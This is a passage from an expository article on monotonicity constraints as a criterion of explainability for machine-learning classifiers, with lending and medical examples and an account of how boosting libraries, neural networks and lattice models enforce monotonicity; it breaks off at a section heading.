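# Monotonicity Constraints as a Criterion of Explainability, and the Debate over Interpretable Models and Post-hoc Explanation

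## What it means for a classifier to be monotone

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, which patients need closer follow-up and which companies look likely to default. Many of these models are hard for anyone to follow, and researchers disagree about what would make their decisions explainable. One proposal is based on a property called monotonicity. A model is monotone in an input if raising that input, with everything else fixed, can move the output in only one direction. If a lending model is monotone in income, a pay rise alone may help an applicant or make no difference, but can never turn an approval into a refusal.

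Unlike most ideas about explainability, monotonicity has an exact definition, and developers can impose it on a model during training. It has therefore become part of a debate about high-stakes decisions. Some researchers hold that these decisions should rest on models people can follow from the start, while others accept a complicated model as long as a separate method explains its output afterwards.

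### Classifiers, black boxes and explanations

A classifier sorts cases into classes using features, which are variables such as income or tumour stage. Most classifiers compute a score, often a probability, and then compare it with a threshold. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, illustrate this with a model for university admissions that has four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good enough grades. An applicant who has passed the exam and has good enough grades, but has no work experience and has applied before, gets a probability of 0.14. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the answer is no. If the same person were applying for the first time, the probability would be 0.61 and the answer would be yes.

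The rest of this discussion uses a simpler example. A lender approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 30 and savings are at least 10, or if income is at least 60 (all in thousands).

A black box is a model that nobody outside can read, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two kinds. A model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any person to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are, or because its owner keeps it secret, in which case it could be quite simple. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and which Rudin believes is not complicated. Outsiders who study a complicated but public model at least know which features go into it, whereas they may have no way to run a secret one.

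An inherently interpretable model has a form restricted so that people can follow how it gets from the features to the output. The loan rule is an example. A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour and is produced by a separate method, without changing the model. One common type, feature attribution, gives each feature a share of the output, as the widely used methods LIME and SHAP do. Another, the counterfactual explanation, gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with savings of 10 instead of 5, you would have got the loan."

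Monotonicity does not fall clearly on either side of this divide. Rudin lists it among the restrictions that can make a model interpretable, but places models that only have to rise with some variable at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from full transparency. A model made of a thousand decision trees can be monotone in every feature and still be too complex for anyone to follow. Conversely, a rule can be short, public and easy to read without being monotone, and Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, warn that a transparent model is not automatically sound.

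### The definition

For a single feature, *Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on decision trees for tabular data, gives the usual wording. A model f is monotonically non-decreasing in feature i if, for any two inputs x and x′ that agree on all other features,

x_i ≤ x′_i implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

For a non-increasing relationship the last inequality turns round.

Developers often want monotonicity in several features at once and have no view about the rest. Chen and Ye therefore split the input into a constrained group, α, and the other features. The model is monotone in the group if f(x_α, z) ≤ f(x′_α, z) whenever every entry of x_α is at most the matching entry of x′_α, for all possible values z of the other features. A model that is monotone in only some of its features is partially monotone. This is the usual case in practice, according to *Monotonic classification*, a review by Cano, Gutiérrez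 and colleagues (2018).

A fully monotone classifier satisfies the condition for all its features together. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, write a ≤ b when a is at most b in every coordinate, and call a classifier κ fully monotonic if

a ≤ b implies κ(a) ≼ κ(b),

where ≼ is the order of the classes. So the classes need an order too. With a loan it is obvious, since refusal ranks below approval. Marques-Silva and colleagues use student grades from F to A. Their classifier takes whichever is larger, a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework marks or the mark for an optional research project, and then cuts that number into grades at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. No mark can rise and drag the grade down.

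Checking one feature at a time is enough to establish the full version, because we can get from a to b by raising the coordinates one after another. If no single step can lower the class, the whole sequence cannot lower it either.

The loan rule is fully monotone because raising income or savings can never undo a condition that the applicant already meets. Higher income can only help to satisfy "at least 30" and "at least 60", and higher savings can only help to satisfy "at least 10".

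No linear rule, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, can reproduce the lender's rule either. The lender refuses an applicant with income 50 and savings 5 and another with income 20 and savings 35, but approves an applicant halfway between them, with income 35 and savings 20. Under a linear rule, the halfway applicant's total would be the average of the other two totals, so if both of those fell short of the threshold, it would too. Monotone classifiers thus form a much larger family than linear classifiers whose weights have the right signs. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2026) makes the same observation with a picture of points that a monotone classifier can separate and a straight line cannot, and allows arbitrary monotone classifiers for that reason.

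Now suppose the lender adds a clause, "refuse if income is above 100", perhaps because a different department serves rich customers. An applicant with an income of 90 gets the loan, and the same applicant with 110 does not. That pair of inputs is a violation, and a single violation means the rule is no longer monotone in income. The rule is still easy to read and still monotone in savings, which makes it partially monotone.

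### What the wording covers

The definition applies to every possible input, including those nobody has yet submitted. If the lender's files hold no applicant with an income above 100, a test on those files will not reveal that the extra clause breaks monotonicity. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), a study of risk scoring, treats the constraint as normative rather than statistical. A model that breaks it is inadmissible however accurate it is, so the constraint has to hold exactly, not just on average over a validation set.

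The inequality is weak, so the output may stay flat as a feature rises, and a model that ignores a feature is monotone in it. A classifier that refuses every loan applicant is therefore monotone in every feature. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, trained a model to predict the return of bladder cancer in 435 patients from a British trial, with the constraint that higher values of seven features could not lower the predicted risk. Three of the seven, tumour stage, tumour grade and carcinoma in situ (an aggressive flat form of the cancer), ranked 17th, 15th and 18th in importance among 18 features. The model met the constraint by nearly ceasing to use them. Abbas and colleagues defend that result because they suspect that the way doctors had treated the sicker patients distorted the data. Still, somebody who hears that the model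 "respects" tumour stage might well think that stage has a substantial effect on its predictions.

Monotonicity covers only some comparisons, because everything else has to stay fixed. The lender approves an applicant with income 40 and savings 12 and refuses one with income 50 and savings 5. The refused applicant earns more but has less in savings, so neither is ahead on both counts and monotonicity doesn't rule out these decisions.

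"Everything else" includes every other feature the model uses, and some of these cannot stay fixed when another changes. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, savings as a share of income, and also approves anyone whose share is at least one half. The classifier is monotone in all three features. Yet an applicant with income 20 and savings 10 gets the loan, and would be refused if their income rose to 25 and their savings stayed the same, because the share would drop to 0.4. This applicant's income cannot rise while savings and the share both stay fixed. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues excluded composite features that re-encoded stage or carcinoma in situ, which could have let the model bypass the constraints.

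### Monotone scores and monotone decisions

The definition can apply to the score or to the final decision. If the score is monotone, the decision is monotone at any fixed threshold, because a rising score cannot fall below a threshold it has already met. Tan relies on the more general fact that chaining monotone steps together gives a monotone result. One score that yields the loan rule is the larger of two numbers, income/60 and the smaller of income/30 and savings/10, with a threshold of 1. This score never falls when income or savings rise. If the lender raises the threshold to 1.5, the rule requires either income of at least 45 with savings of at least 15, or income of at least 90, and it is still monotone.

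A model can make monotone decisions at one threshold without having a monotone score. A second model could make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but give a score of 0.9 to applicants who earn between 60 and 80 and 0.8 to those who earn more. Both groups get the loan, so the dip doesn't show in the decisions. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.85, the higher earners are rejected while the lower earners are still approved. The score is guaranteed to be monotone only when the decisions are monotone at every threshold. This matters to anyone who uses the score itself, for instance to set an interest rate.

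### Order and direction

A classifier can be monotone only in a feature whose values have an order, such as income but not marital status. The constraint must also match the direction of the relationship. Tao's classifier judges whether advertisements on two shopping sites describe the same product. A large price gap counts against a match, so Tao uses the negated gap as the feature, and larger values then always mean greater similarity. Developers can also leave the feature unchanged and require a decreasing relationship. Cano and colleagues use both directions in their house price example, where the price should rise with the number of rooms and fall with local pollution.

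Somebody has to choose the direction of a monotonicity constraint, and a model can satisfy the constraint even if that direction is wrong. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of credit-default models, includes a test in which the constraints were deliberately set opposite to economic sense, and the resulting models were still monotone.

Ordinary monotonicity also doesn't constrain how features compare with one another, so some researchers have added conditions that do. Chen and Ye define pairwise monotonicity, under which an increase in one feature must raise the prediction at least as much as an equal increase in another. The strong version requires this at every point, so one more felony should always raise predicted reoffending at least as much as one more misdemeanour. The weak version requires it only where the two features start from equal values, as when a lender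 compares recent late payments with an equal number of old ones.

Their credit example shows what goes wrong without the extra condition. A model predicts a default probability of 0.5 for a borrower with one payment over 60 days late and another 30 to 59 days late, but 0.4 for a borrower with two payments over 60 days late. The model is monotone in both counts, but it gives the first borrower a reason to leave the second bill unpaid for another month.

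### Correlation and cause

A correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model trained on it is monotone. In the bladder-cancer study, recurrence rose with the number of tumours, as urologists expect. Abbas and colleagues then trained a version of their model without constraints and moved each patient's tumour count to the next-worse value seen in the trial, leaving everything else unchanged. Predicted risk fell in 19.7% of these tests. Monotonicity concerns pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature, whereas a correlation averages over patients who differ in many ways at once, so a flexible model can follow the average trend and still change its prediction in the wrong direction for many individuals.

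Even in a simple model, a feature's coefficient can have the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) includes a model of horse races in which one feature is a horse's mean finishing position in past races, where a larger number is worse. This feature's correlation with winning is negative (-0.12), as expected, but its coefficient in the full model is positive (+0.65) because the model also estimates an ability score for each horse, which already contains much of the same information. With all else fixed, a worse record raises the horse's score.

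The data may violate monotonicity. In an example from Cano and colleagues, one student does no better than another on any of 22 assessments but receives a higher final mark. No monotone classifier can reproduce both marks. Tao measures how far a data set is from monotone by the smallest number of its labels that a monotone classifier can get wrong, which is zero exactly when the data set is monotone.

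A rule can be monotone in savings, so that a bigger balance cannot hurt an application, even if saving more does not make a person likelier to repay. Abbas and colleagues say explicitly that their constraint is not a causal claim, because it limits the model's output and does not estimate the effect of any treatment. Rudin makes a similar point about purely predictive models in general, where a variable's importance does not reflect a causal link to the outcome.

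### Origins

Monotone classifiers are older than the present debate. Cano and colleagues trace monotone decision trees to Ben-David, whose 1995 algorithm added a measure of non-monotonicity to a classical tree-building method. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, used monotonicity as side information for models of credit-card applications and medical diagnosis. In 1997 Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, presented a neural network whose structure guaranteed monotonicity. Sill believed it was the first such model in the academic literature, although Tan cites networks with non-negative weights from 1993. Sill aimed to improve prediction by using prior knowledge, with little concern for explanation. As late as 2021, Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied monotonicity far less in relation to explainability.

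## The case for monotonicity as a criterion of explainability

Sill wanted monotone networks because they might predict better. Researchers who treat monotonicity as a test of explainability care more about how a developer can answer someone who questions a decision. Potharst and Feelders (2002) gave an early version of this argument in *Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints*, using the example of employers who select applicants by test scores. A monotone rule can never select one applicant and reject another who did at least as well on every test. Duivesteijn and Feelders also note, in *Nearest Neighbour Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, that monotonicity may be an important requirement for anyone who has to explain and justify acceptances and rejections.

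Tao applies the argument to entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. An advertisement on Amazon may call a product "MS Word" while one on eBay calls it "Microsoft Word Processor", so a search for identical names would miss the match. Developers therefore compute several similarity scores for each pair of advertisements, such as one for the names and one for the descriptions. People decide by hand whether some of the pairs match, and a classifier trained on their decisions labels the rest.

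Suppose the classifier accepts a pair with similarity scores of 0.6 for names and 0.5 for descriptions, but rejects a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The developer cannot explain the rejection by saying that the names or descriptions were too different, since both were even more different in the accepted pair. Tao calls this situation "difficult to explain" and concludes that "monotonicity ensures explainable learning".

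Entity matching suits the argument for monotonicity unusually well because developers design each feature so that a larger value means greater similarity, which settles the direction of the constraint before training. Extending the argument to lending requires another reason for the direction, because income was not designed to measure how good a borrower someone is.

### What should count in a person's favour

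Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, argue on ethical grounds that a model should not penalise people for attributes that ought to count in their favour, such as good grades. They call this rule deontological because it governs how the model treats each person, whereas most research on fairness in machine learning compares statistics for whole groups.

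To show how easily models violate monotonicity, Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on records of American law students. The network predicted whether a student would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and the score on the LSAT (the law school admission test). Among students with an LSAT score of 15, it gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it gave those with an LSAT score of 10 a better chance than those with 15. A law school that awarded scholarships by these predictions would put some applicants at a disadvantage for having higher grades or LSAT scores.

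The network had 19,064 training examples for only two features, but few students had some combinations of the two, and Wang and Gupta suspect that it fitted noise there. They add that accurate data can produce the same result. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, its best students would make a 2.7 look better than it is. An admissions officer could then correctly explain why the network favoured a 2.7, but the applicant with a 3.5 would still have a legitimate complaint.

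The result in their credit example has a similar cause. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, only 122 training examples concerned payments three or more months late. A model without constraints predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind.

Wang and Gupta also use constraints to favour people who are worse off, as in the American policy of giving sicker patients a higher score for a transplant. They trained a model to score teachers' funding requests and required that, all else equal, a poorer school never get a lower score than a richer one. This constraint comes from a policy and doesn't depend on a belief that poverty makes a project more likely to succeed. A developer would cite the policy if a richer school complained.

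This protection applies only when all else is equal. A model can favour the poorer of any two otherwise equal schools and still give poorer schools lower scores on average, because they may do worse on other features. Conversely, Wang and Gupta prove that a model with equal average scores for all groups can violate monotonicity by any amount.

### Reading one feature at a time

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, observe that people generally find linear classifiers readable. If a linear model gives savings a positive weight, more savings raise an applicant's score, whatever their income. In other models the features may interact, so that extra savings help one applicant and hurt another. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez think complex models are hard to interpret because of such interactions. A monotone model has some of the simplicity of a linear one, because a feature never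 helps one person and hurts another.

The size of the effect can still vary greatly. Under the lender's rule from the previous section (income of at least 30 with savings of at least 10, or income of at least 60), raising savings from 5 to 10 gets the loan approved for an applicant with an income of 40, but makes no difference for applicants with incomes of 20 or 70. Monotonicity ensures that saving more cannot hurt an applicant, but whether it helps depends on income.

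The MonoNet network also requires its output to be monotone only in a small set of new features, which its unconstrained early layers learn from the original inputs. Somebody then has to work out what these features mean. On data about which adults earn more than $50,000, one learned feature had high values mostly for women who had never married and low values mostly for married men. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez concede that learning monotone features is not enough to make a model fully interpretable.

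### Advice that an applicant can follow

Some explanations are supposed to help people get a better decision next time, a goal known as recourse. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that recourse implicitly depends on monotonicity. They imagine a lender whose model has learned that people with two to four years in their current job are good candidates for credit, while people with five or more years are not.

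If a lender's model is not monotonic in time on the job, an applicant with one year in her job could be told, accurately, that "with two years in your job, you would have got the loan." If she reapplies after five years, the lender could refuse her again, although she did more than the explanation recommended. Barocas and colleagues stress that people often cannot hit an exact value. They may overshoot it or get only part of the way, and without monotonicity either could leave them worse off than before.

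Interactions can cause the same trouble. In another of their examples, more debt makes an applicant less attractive to the lender below a certain income and more attractive above it. An applicant who follows advice to pay off a loan, and gets a pay rise in the meantime, might find that the repayment now counts against them.

With a monotone model, the value in the explanation becomes a minimum. If the lender tells an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 that savings of 10 would have been enough, then 15 would also be enough, and 8 would not hurt the applicant's chances. Barocas and colleagues describe the guarantee as a chance of success that consistently improves, but the usual definition of monotonicity lets the output stay flat, so it guarantees only that the chance never gets worse.

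Monotonicity also helps with explanations that only name a feature. American lenders have to give rejected applicants the main reasons, and a reason may be as short as "length of employment". If the model is not monotone in that feature, the applicant cannot tell whether their employment was too short or too long.

The guarantee still assumes that nothing else changes, but real actions often change several features at once. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who hears that a higher income would help and takes a better-paid job. Income goes up, but length of employment falls, and the lender may refuse again even if the model is monotone in both features.

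### What an exact definition buys

Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and so cannot have an all-purpose definition. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez complain that researchers have not agreed on one and therefore lack standards for comparing methods. It is hard to say what would settle a disagreement about whether a list of twelve rules is interpretable, whereas a team can show that a model is not monotone in income by producing two applicants who differ only in income and whose scores are in the wrong order.

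A given model is either monotone or not. Cano and colleagues recorded whether the output of each algorithm in their review is completely monotone, and the answer is "no" for several algorithms designed for monotone problems, including Ben-David's from 1995. Developers can also count violations, as Abbas and colleagues did for tumour count in their bladder-cancer model. The count depends on how they choose the pairs to compare, but anyone who repeats the same test on the same model will get the same answer.

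This precision depends on somebody first choosing the features and directions. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about which features should have a consistent effect on the survival of prostate cancer patients. Clinicians expect that, other things being equal, survival does not rise with cancer stage. A neural network and an ensemble of decision trees trained on the same data both violated this expectation, in different ways.

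Experts seem to care about such expectations. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (published online in 2018, but dating from the early 2000s) describes an experiment with two medical data sets, one on screening for dementia. A program learned rules from each, with and without monotonicity constraints, and experts said how willing they would be to use the rules in practice. On average they preferred the rules learned with constraints. Both sets of rules were readable, so the result suggests that monotonicity makes a readable model more acceptable. The experiment did not test whether monotonicity helps people understand a model they cannot read.

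A violation is also of limited use to a person who wants a decision reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list monotonicity among the rules of thumb by which people judge decisions. Suppose a model approves an applicant with an income of 40 and refuses an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 45. If creditworthiness does not fall with income, the model has made at least one mistake, but the mistake might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues show more generally that a conflict between a correct rule of this kind and an explanation of the model can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but such a conflict doesn't establish that the lender should overturn the refusal.

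### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Some decisions that break monotonicity are easy to explain, so a model doesn't have to be monotone for people to understand how it reached a decision. The lender that refuses incomes above 100 because another department serves rich customers can state its reason in one sentence. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example based on evidence, in which exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow, which can legitimately lower the estimated chance of repayment.

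Tao's argument supports the narrower claim that, where people agree a feature should only ever count in someone's favour, monotonicity in that feature is necessary for justifying the model's decisions to the people they affect. If someone loses out because the model violates this condition, the developer has no acceptable reason to offer them. The condition does not apply directly to inputs without an order, such as photographs or addresses.

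It is much easier to show that monotonicity is not sufficient for explainability. A lender might use 20 yes/no features, with each yes counting in the applicant's favour. There are 184,756 ways to have exactly ten yeses. Any two of these combinations each have a yes where the other has a no, so monotonicity does not determine which should do better. The lender could approve everyone with eleven or more yeses, refuse everyone with nine or fewer, and toss a coin once for each combination of ten. This classifier would be monotone in all 20 features, but nobody could give a reason for any of the 184,756 decisions made by coin toss.

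More realistic models have the same weakness. Two lenders may both use models that are monotone in income and savings, while one model relies almost entirely on income and the other almost entirely on savings. An applicant who knows only that the models are monotone cannot tell which lender to try or how income and savings interact. Rudin recommends models with few features partly because people can see how the variables interact.

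Wang and Gupta call monotonicity constraints necessary and useful for responsible AI but "certainly not sufficient", and they say the method is completely effective only if developers identify and constrain all the relevant features.

### Comparing one feature with another

One reply is to keep the exactness and add more conditions, such as Chen and Ye's pairwise monotonicity. Their conditions apply to cases where each of two people is ahead of the other on some feature, which ordinary monotonicity does not cover.

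Let x_β be the more serious feature, such as the number of payments more than 60 days late, and x_γ the less serious one, such as the number 30 to 59 days late. Write z for all the other features, and let f be the predicted probability of default. The model is strongly monotone in x_β over x_γ if

f(x_β, x_γ + c, z) ≤ f(x_β + c, x_γ, z)

for all values of the features and every positive c. Adding some number of serious late payments must raise the prediction at least as much as adding the same number of milder ones. Weak pairwise monotonicity demands this only where x_β = x_γ. Chen and Ye also require the model to be monotone in each of the two features separately.

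The weak version suits features whose importance depends on how much has already accumulated, such as recent and older late payments. Features that differ in severity need the strong version. The reason is visible in the full numbers of the credit example from the previous section, in which one late payment of each kind looked riskier than two serious ones.

| Late payments | True probability of default | Additive model |
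|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One of 30–59 days | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two of 30–59 days | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One over 60 days | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two over 60 days | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One of each | 0.35 | 0.5 |

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Many researchers consider such models transparent because a reader can look at the curves one by one. If the training data contain no borrower with one late payment of each kind, this additive model fits all the data perfectly. For such a borrower, it adds 0.2 and 0.3 to predict 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 for two serious late payments.

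The error does not violate the weak condition. Starting from no late payments of either kind, one serious late payment gives 0.3 and one milder one gives 0.2, while two serious ones give 0.4 and two milder ones give 0.3, so both comparisons are in the right order. The strong condition also covers borrowers who already have one serious late payment. For them, another serious one gives 0.4 but a milder one gives 0.5, which violates the condition.

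Chen and Ye prove that additive models have a general problem with the strong condition. In such a model, the effect of one more serious late payment depends only on how many serious ones the borrower already has. The strong condition requires even the smallest of these effects to be at least as large as the largest effect of a milder late payment. If the risk levels off after several serious late payments, so that one more makes no difference, then a milder late payment can never make a difference either, even for a borrower with an otherwise clean record.

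Effects that level off are common, so developers who want the strong condition usually cannot keep a separate curve for each feature. Chen and Ye's model puts the affected features into a joint function and leaves the rest additive. This makes the model fairer to borrowers with milder late payments, but readers have to study several features together, which additive models were meant to avoid.

The pairwise conditions also don't fix the size of the effects. They require a serious late payment to count at least as much as a milder one, so a model that ignores both satisfies them. A classifier that refuses everyone therefore passes every test in this section. Researchers who compute exact explanations by logic, which is easier for monotone models, exclude constant classifiers by definition, as *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) does. But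 a classifier that approves everyone with an income above ten million a year and nobody else is not constant, and it still meets all the conditions.

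## How a model is made monotone and how that is checked

A developer building a monotone model first lists the features to constrain and the direction for each. For the credit benchmark *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev took the directions from economic reasoning and earlier research on credit risk, and looked for supporting evidence only in the training data. Koklev also checked that each feature's numeric codes followed the order of their meanings. If a file codes employment as 1 for a long-standing job and 5 for no job, requiring that approval never fall as the code rises would favour the unemployed. Koklev left a feature unconstrained where the evidence was mixed.

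### Linear and additive models

A linear model is monotone in savings exactly when its weight on savings is not negative. The developer trains the model as usual but forbids a negative weight on savings. If savings is the only constrained feature and training without the constraint would give it a negative weight, the constrained model gives it a weight of zero, which removes savings from the model. The same rule works for logistic regression, because the curve that turns its weighted sum into a probability only rises.

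An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_m(x_m).

An additive model is monotone in savings exactly when its savings curve never falls. If the trained curve falls anywhere, developers can repair it with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Suppose the curve adds 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 to the score at savings of 5, 10, 15 and 20, and equally many borrowers have each amount. The second and third values are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the curve becomes 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

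In GitHub's *Monotone models* thread, developers of explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, discuss whether to enforce monotonicity during training or afterwards. When they enforced it during training, the models tended to reproduce the forbidden pattern through correlated features. For example, if savings may not lower the score, the curve for a closely related feature such as account balance can bend down instead. Repairing the savings curve after training prevents this because the other curves stay fixed, but they then cannot adjust to the repair. The developers thought the later repair might be better but wanted to investigate further.

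A third option is to let the model break the constraint during training but charge it for doing so. Chen and Ye train their neural additive models by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty, which for a constrained feature x_α is

λ ∫ max(0, −∂f/∂x_α)² dx.

The derivative ∂f/∂x_α is the slope of the score in that feature. The penalty is zero unless the slope is negative, in which case it grows with the square of the slope. λ sets how much violations matter compared with prediction errors. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, and Tan objects that the remaining violations depend on the input and are hard to audit.

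### Boosted trees

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes/no questions to a leaf, which holds a number. Gradient boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so the software only has to keep each tree monotone.

Suppose a tree in a lending model first splits applicants at savings of 10. Those below get −0.2 and those above get 0.5, where a higher score favours approval. An increasing constraint on savings allows this split. If the two values were swapped, the software would reject the split and look for another.

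That check is not enough, because a later split on income can break monotonicity in savings. Suppose the software next splits the left group by income and gives 0.7 to those who earn more than 60. An applicant with income 70 and savings 5 now gets 0.7, but the same applicant with savings 15 gets 0.5.

The usual remedy sets a bound when the software makes the first split. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, does this in *split_evaluator.h* by taking the midpoint of the two values, here (−0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.15. Later leaves on the left cannot go above this number, and later leaves on the right cannot go below it. The leaf that would have had 0.7 gets 0.15 instead, as does a later leaf on the right that would have had −0.1. Every branch inherits the bounds of the branch above it. For a decreasing constraint, the upper limit applies on the right and the lower limit on the left.

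Two applicants who differ only in savings show why this works. They give the same answer to every question that isn't about savings, so they follow the same path through the tree until a question about savings separates them. The one with less savings then goes left, where no leaf exceeds the midpoint, and the other goes right, where no leaf is below it.

The midpoint is a stricter cap than necessary. In the lending example, 0.5 on the left would still have kept the order, but the cap allows only 0.15. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposes two looser rules and shows the difference with a small example. A first split on the constrained feature gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. A second split divides the right side by another feature into 0.5 at the top and 0.8 at the bottom. Some points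 at the bottom left have a true value of 0.7.

- The midpoint rule caps these points at 0.45.
- The faster of the new rules uses the values on the other side as the bound, and updates it when that side splits again. The cap is first 0.6 and then 0.5, the lowest value on the right.
- The slower rule also tracks which leaves face each other. Points at the bottom left only have to stay below the bottom right, which is 0.8, so they can get their true value of 0.7.

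The faster rule takes about as long as the midpoint rule, while the slower one can take up to twice as long in extreme cases.

Auguste and colleagues also noticed that a constrained split near the top of a tree restricts almost every leaf below it, but the software picks the split with the largest immediate gain, without accounting for this restriction. They therefore multiply the gain of a constrained split by a factor that depends on its depth. With the penalty set to 2, the factor is 0 at the top two levels, which rules out constrained splits there, 0.5 at the third level and 0.75 at the fourth. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, the new rule and the penalty together reduced the model's error relative to the midpoint rule by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point.

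### How the libraries differ

In XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the three main gradient-boosting libraries, a developer marks each feature with 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint. XGBoost's guide *Monotonic Constraints* shows the effect on artificial data with a rising trend and a wave added to it. The unconstrained model reproduces the wave, while the constrained one keeps the rise and flattens the wave.

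XGBoost can save time by considering only a limited number of places to split each feature. If a constraint rules out all of them, the tree stops growing earlier than it needs to. Developers can reduce this problem by allowing more candidate splits. When two leaves are in the wrong order in a tree that predicts several outputs at once, newer versions of XGBoost instead give both leaves the same value, within the inherited bounds.

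LightGBM offers three methods, called basic, intermediate and advanced, which match the midpoint rule and the two looser ones. The default, basic, doesn't slow training but over-constrains the predictions. LightGBM can also put a small linear model in each leaf instead of a number. It then applies the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits the linear models, so the final model isn't guaranteed to be monotone.

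CatBoost accepts monotonicity constraints only on numerical features and only when it trains on a CPU. Koklev reports that it combines symmetric trees, which ask the same question at every node of a level, with a form of shrinkage that adjusts the leaf values at each step. CatBoost's documentation describes shrinkage as multiplying the model by a factor between 0 and 1. Such a factor cannot change which of two applicants scores higher, so shrinkage in this sense cannot make a non-monotone tree monotone, and CatBoost must also control the order of the leaf values.

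### Neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function called an activation. If no weight is negative and no activation decreases as its input rises, raising an input to the network cannot lower the output of any unit in the first layer, and therefore in any later layer. Developers can guarantee positive weights by computing each one as log(1 + e^θ), where training can set θ to any number. The constants can have either sign. If only some features need constraints, only the weights on paths from those features to the output must be nonnegative.

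This method restricts the network more than monotonicity requires. The most common activation, ReLU, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its graph bends upwards. Adding such curves with non-negative weights gives another curve that bends upwards, and applying ReLU keeps that shape. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore represent effects that grow or stay constant as an input increases, but not effects that level off, as when the first 10,000 of savings matters more than the next 10,000.

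Tan uses the curve log(1 + x) to illustrate the problem. It is 0 at x = 0 and about 2.20 at x = 8. A curve that bends upwards and passes through both points is at most 1.10 at x = 4, where the true value is 1.61. Adding units or layers doesn't help. An ordinary network can fit the curve because a negative weight turns an upward bend into a downward one.

One solution is to use activations that bend both ways, such as the S-shaped tanh, as Tan does. Tan's survey describes several others. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) mixed activations that level off with ones that don't. Sartor and colleagues (2025) showed that networks with non-negative weights and ReLU-like activations can approximate any monotone function, provided the side on which the activations level off alternates from layer to layer.

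Other designs build monotonicity into the network without relying on non-negative weights throughout. Sill's 1997 network outputs the largest of several minimums of linear functions with weights of the right sign. The lender's score in the first section has this form, since it is the larger of income/60 and the minimum of income/30 and savings/10. Sill's design can approximate any monotone function but was hard to train, and Igel proposed a smoother version in 2024. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) made a network's output positive and used the area under it as the model's score, which can only grow as the input increases. Kitouni and colleagues (2023) limited how steeply a network can fall and added a straight line that rises at least as fast, so the sum never falls.

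### Calibrated lattices

A lattice is a look-up table that fills in the values between its entries. Developers usually put a calibrator in front of it for each feature. A calibrator is a curve made of straight segments that meet at fixed input values, and training sets only its height at those values. If the heights are in increasing order, the whole curve increases. *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) describes both parts.

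Suppose calibrators have turned income and savings into numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest lattice for two features has four entries, one for each corner of the unit square.

| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 0.3 |
| High income | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An applicant halfway up the range of both features gets the average of the four entries, 0.35. The lattice is monotone in income if each entry in the bottom row is at least as large as the one above it, and monotone in savings if each entry on the right is at least as large as the one on its left. The developer trains the model with these four inequalities as constraints. Unlike an additive model, the table can represent interactions. Here, high savings add 0.3 for someone with a low income but 0.7 for someone with a high one.

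With 20 features, even the smallest lattice has 2²⁰ entries, more than a million. To limit the size, developers combine many small lattices, each with a few features, or stack them in layers as deep lattice networks. According to Tan, commercial ranking systems already use these networks.

### Monotone features for credit histories

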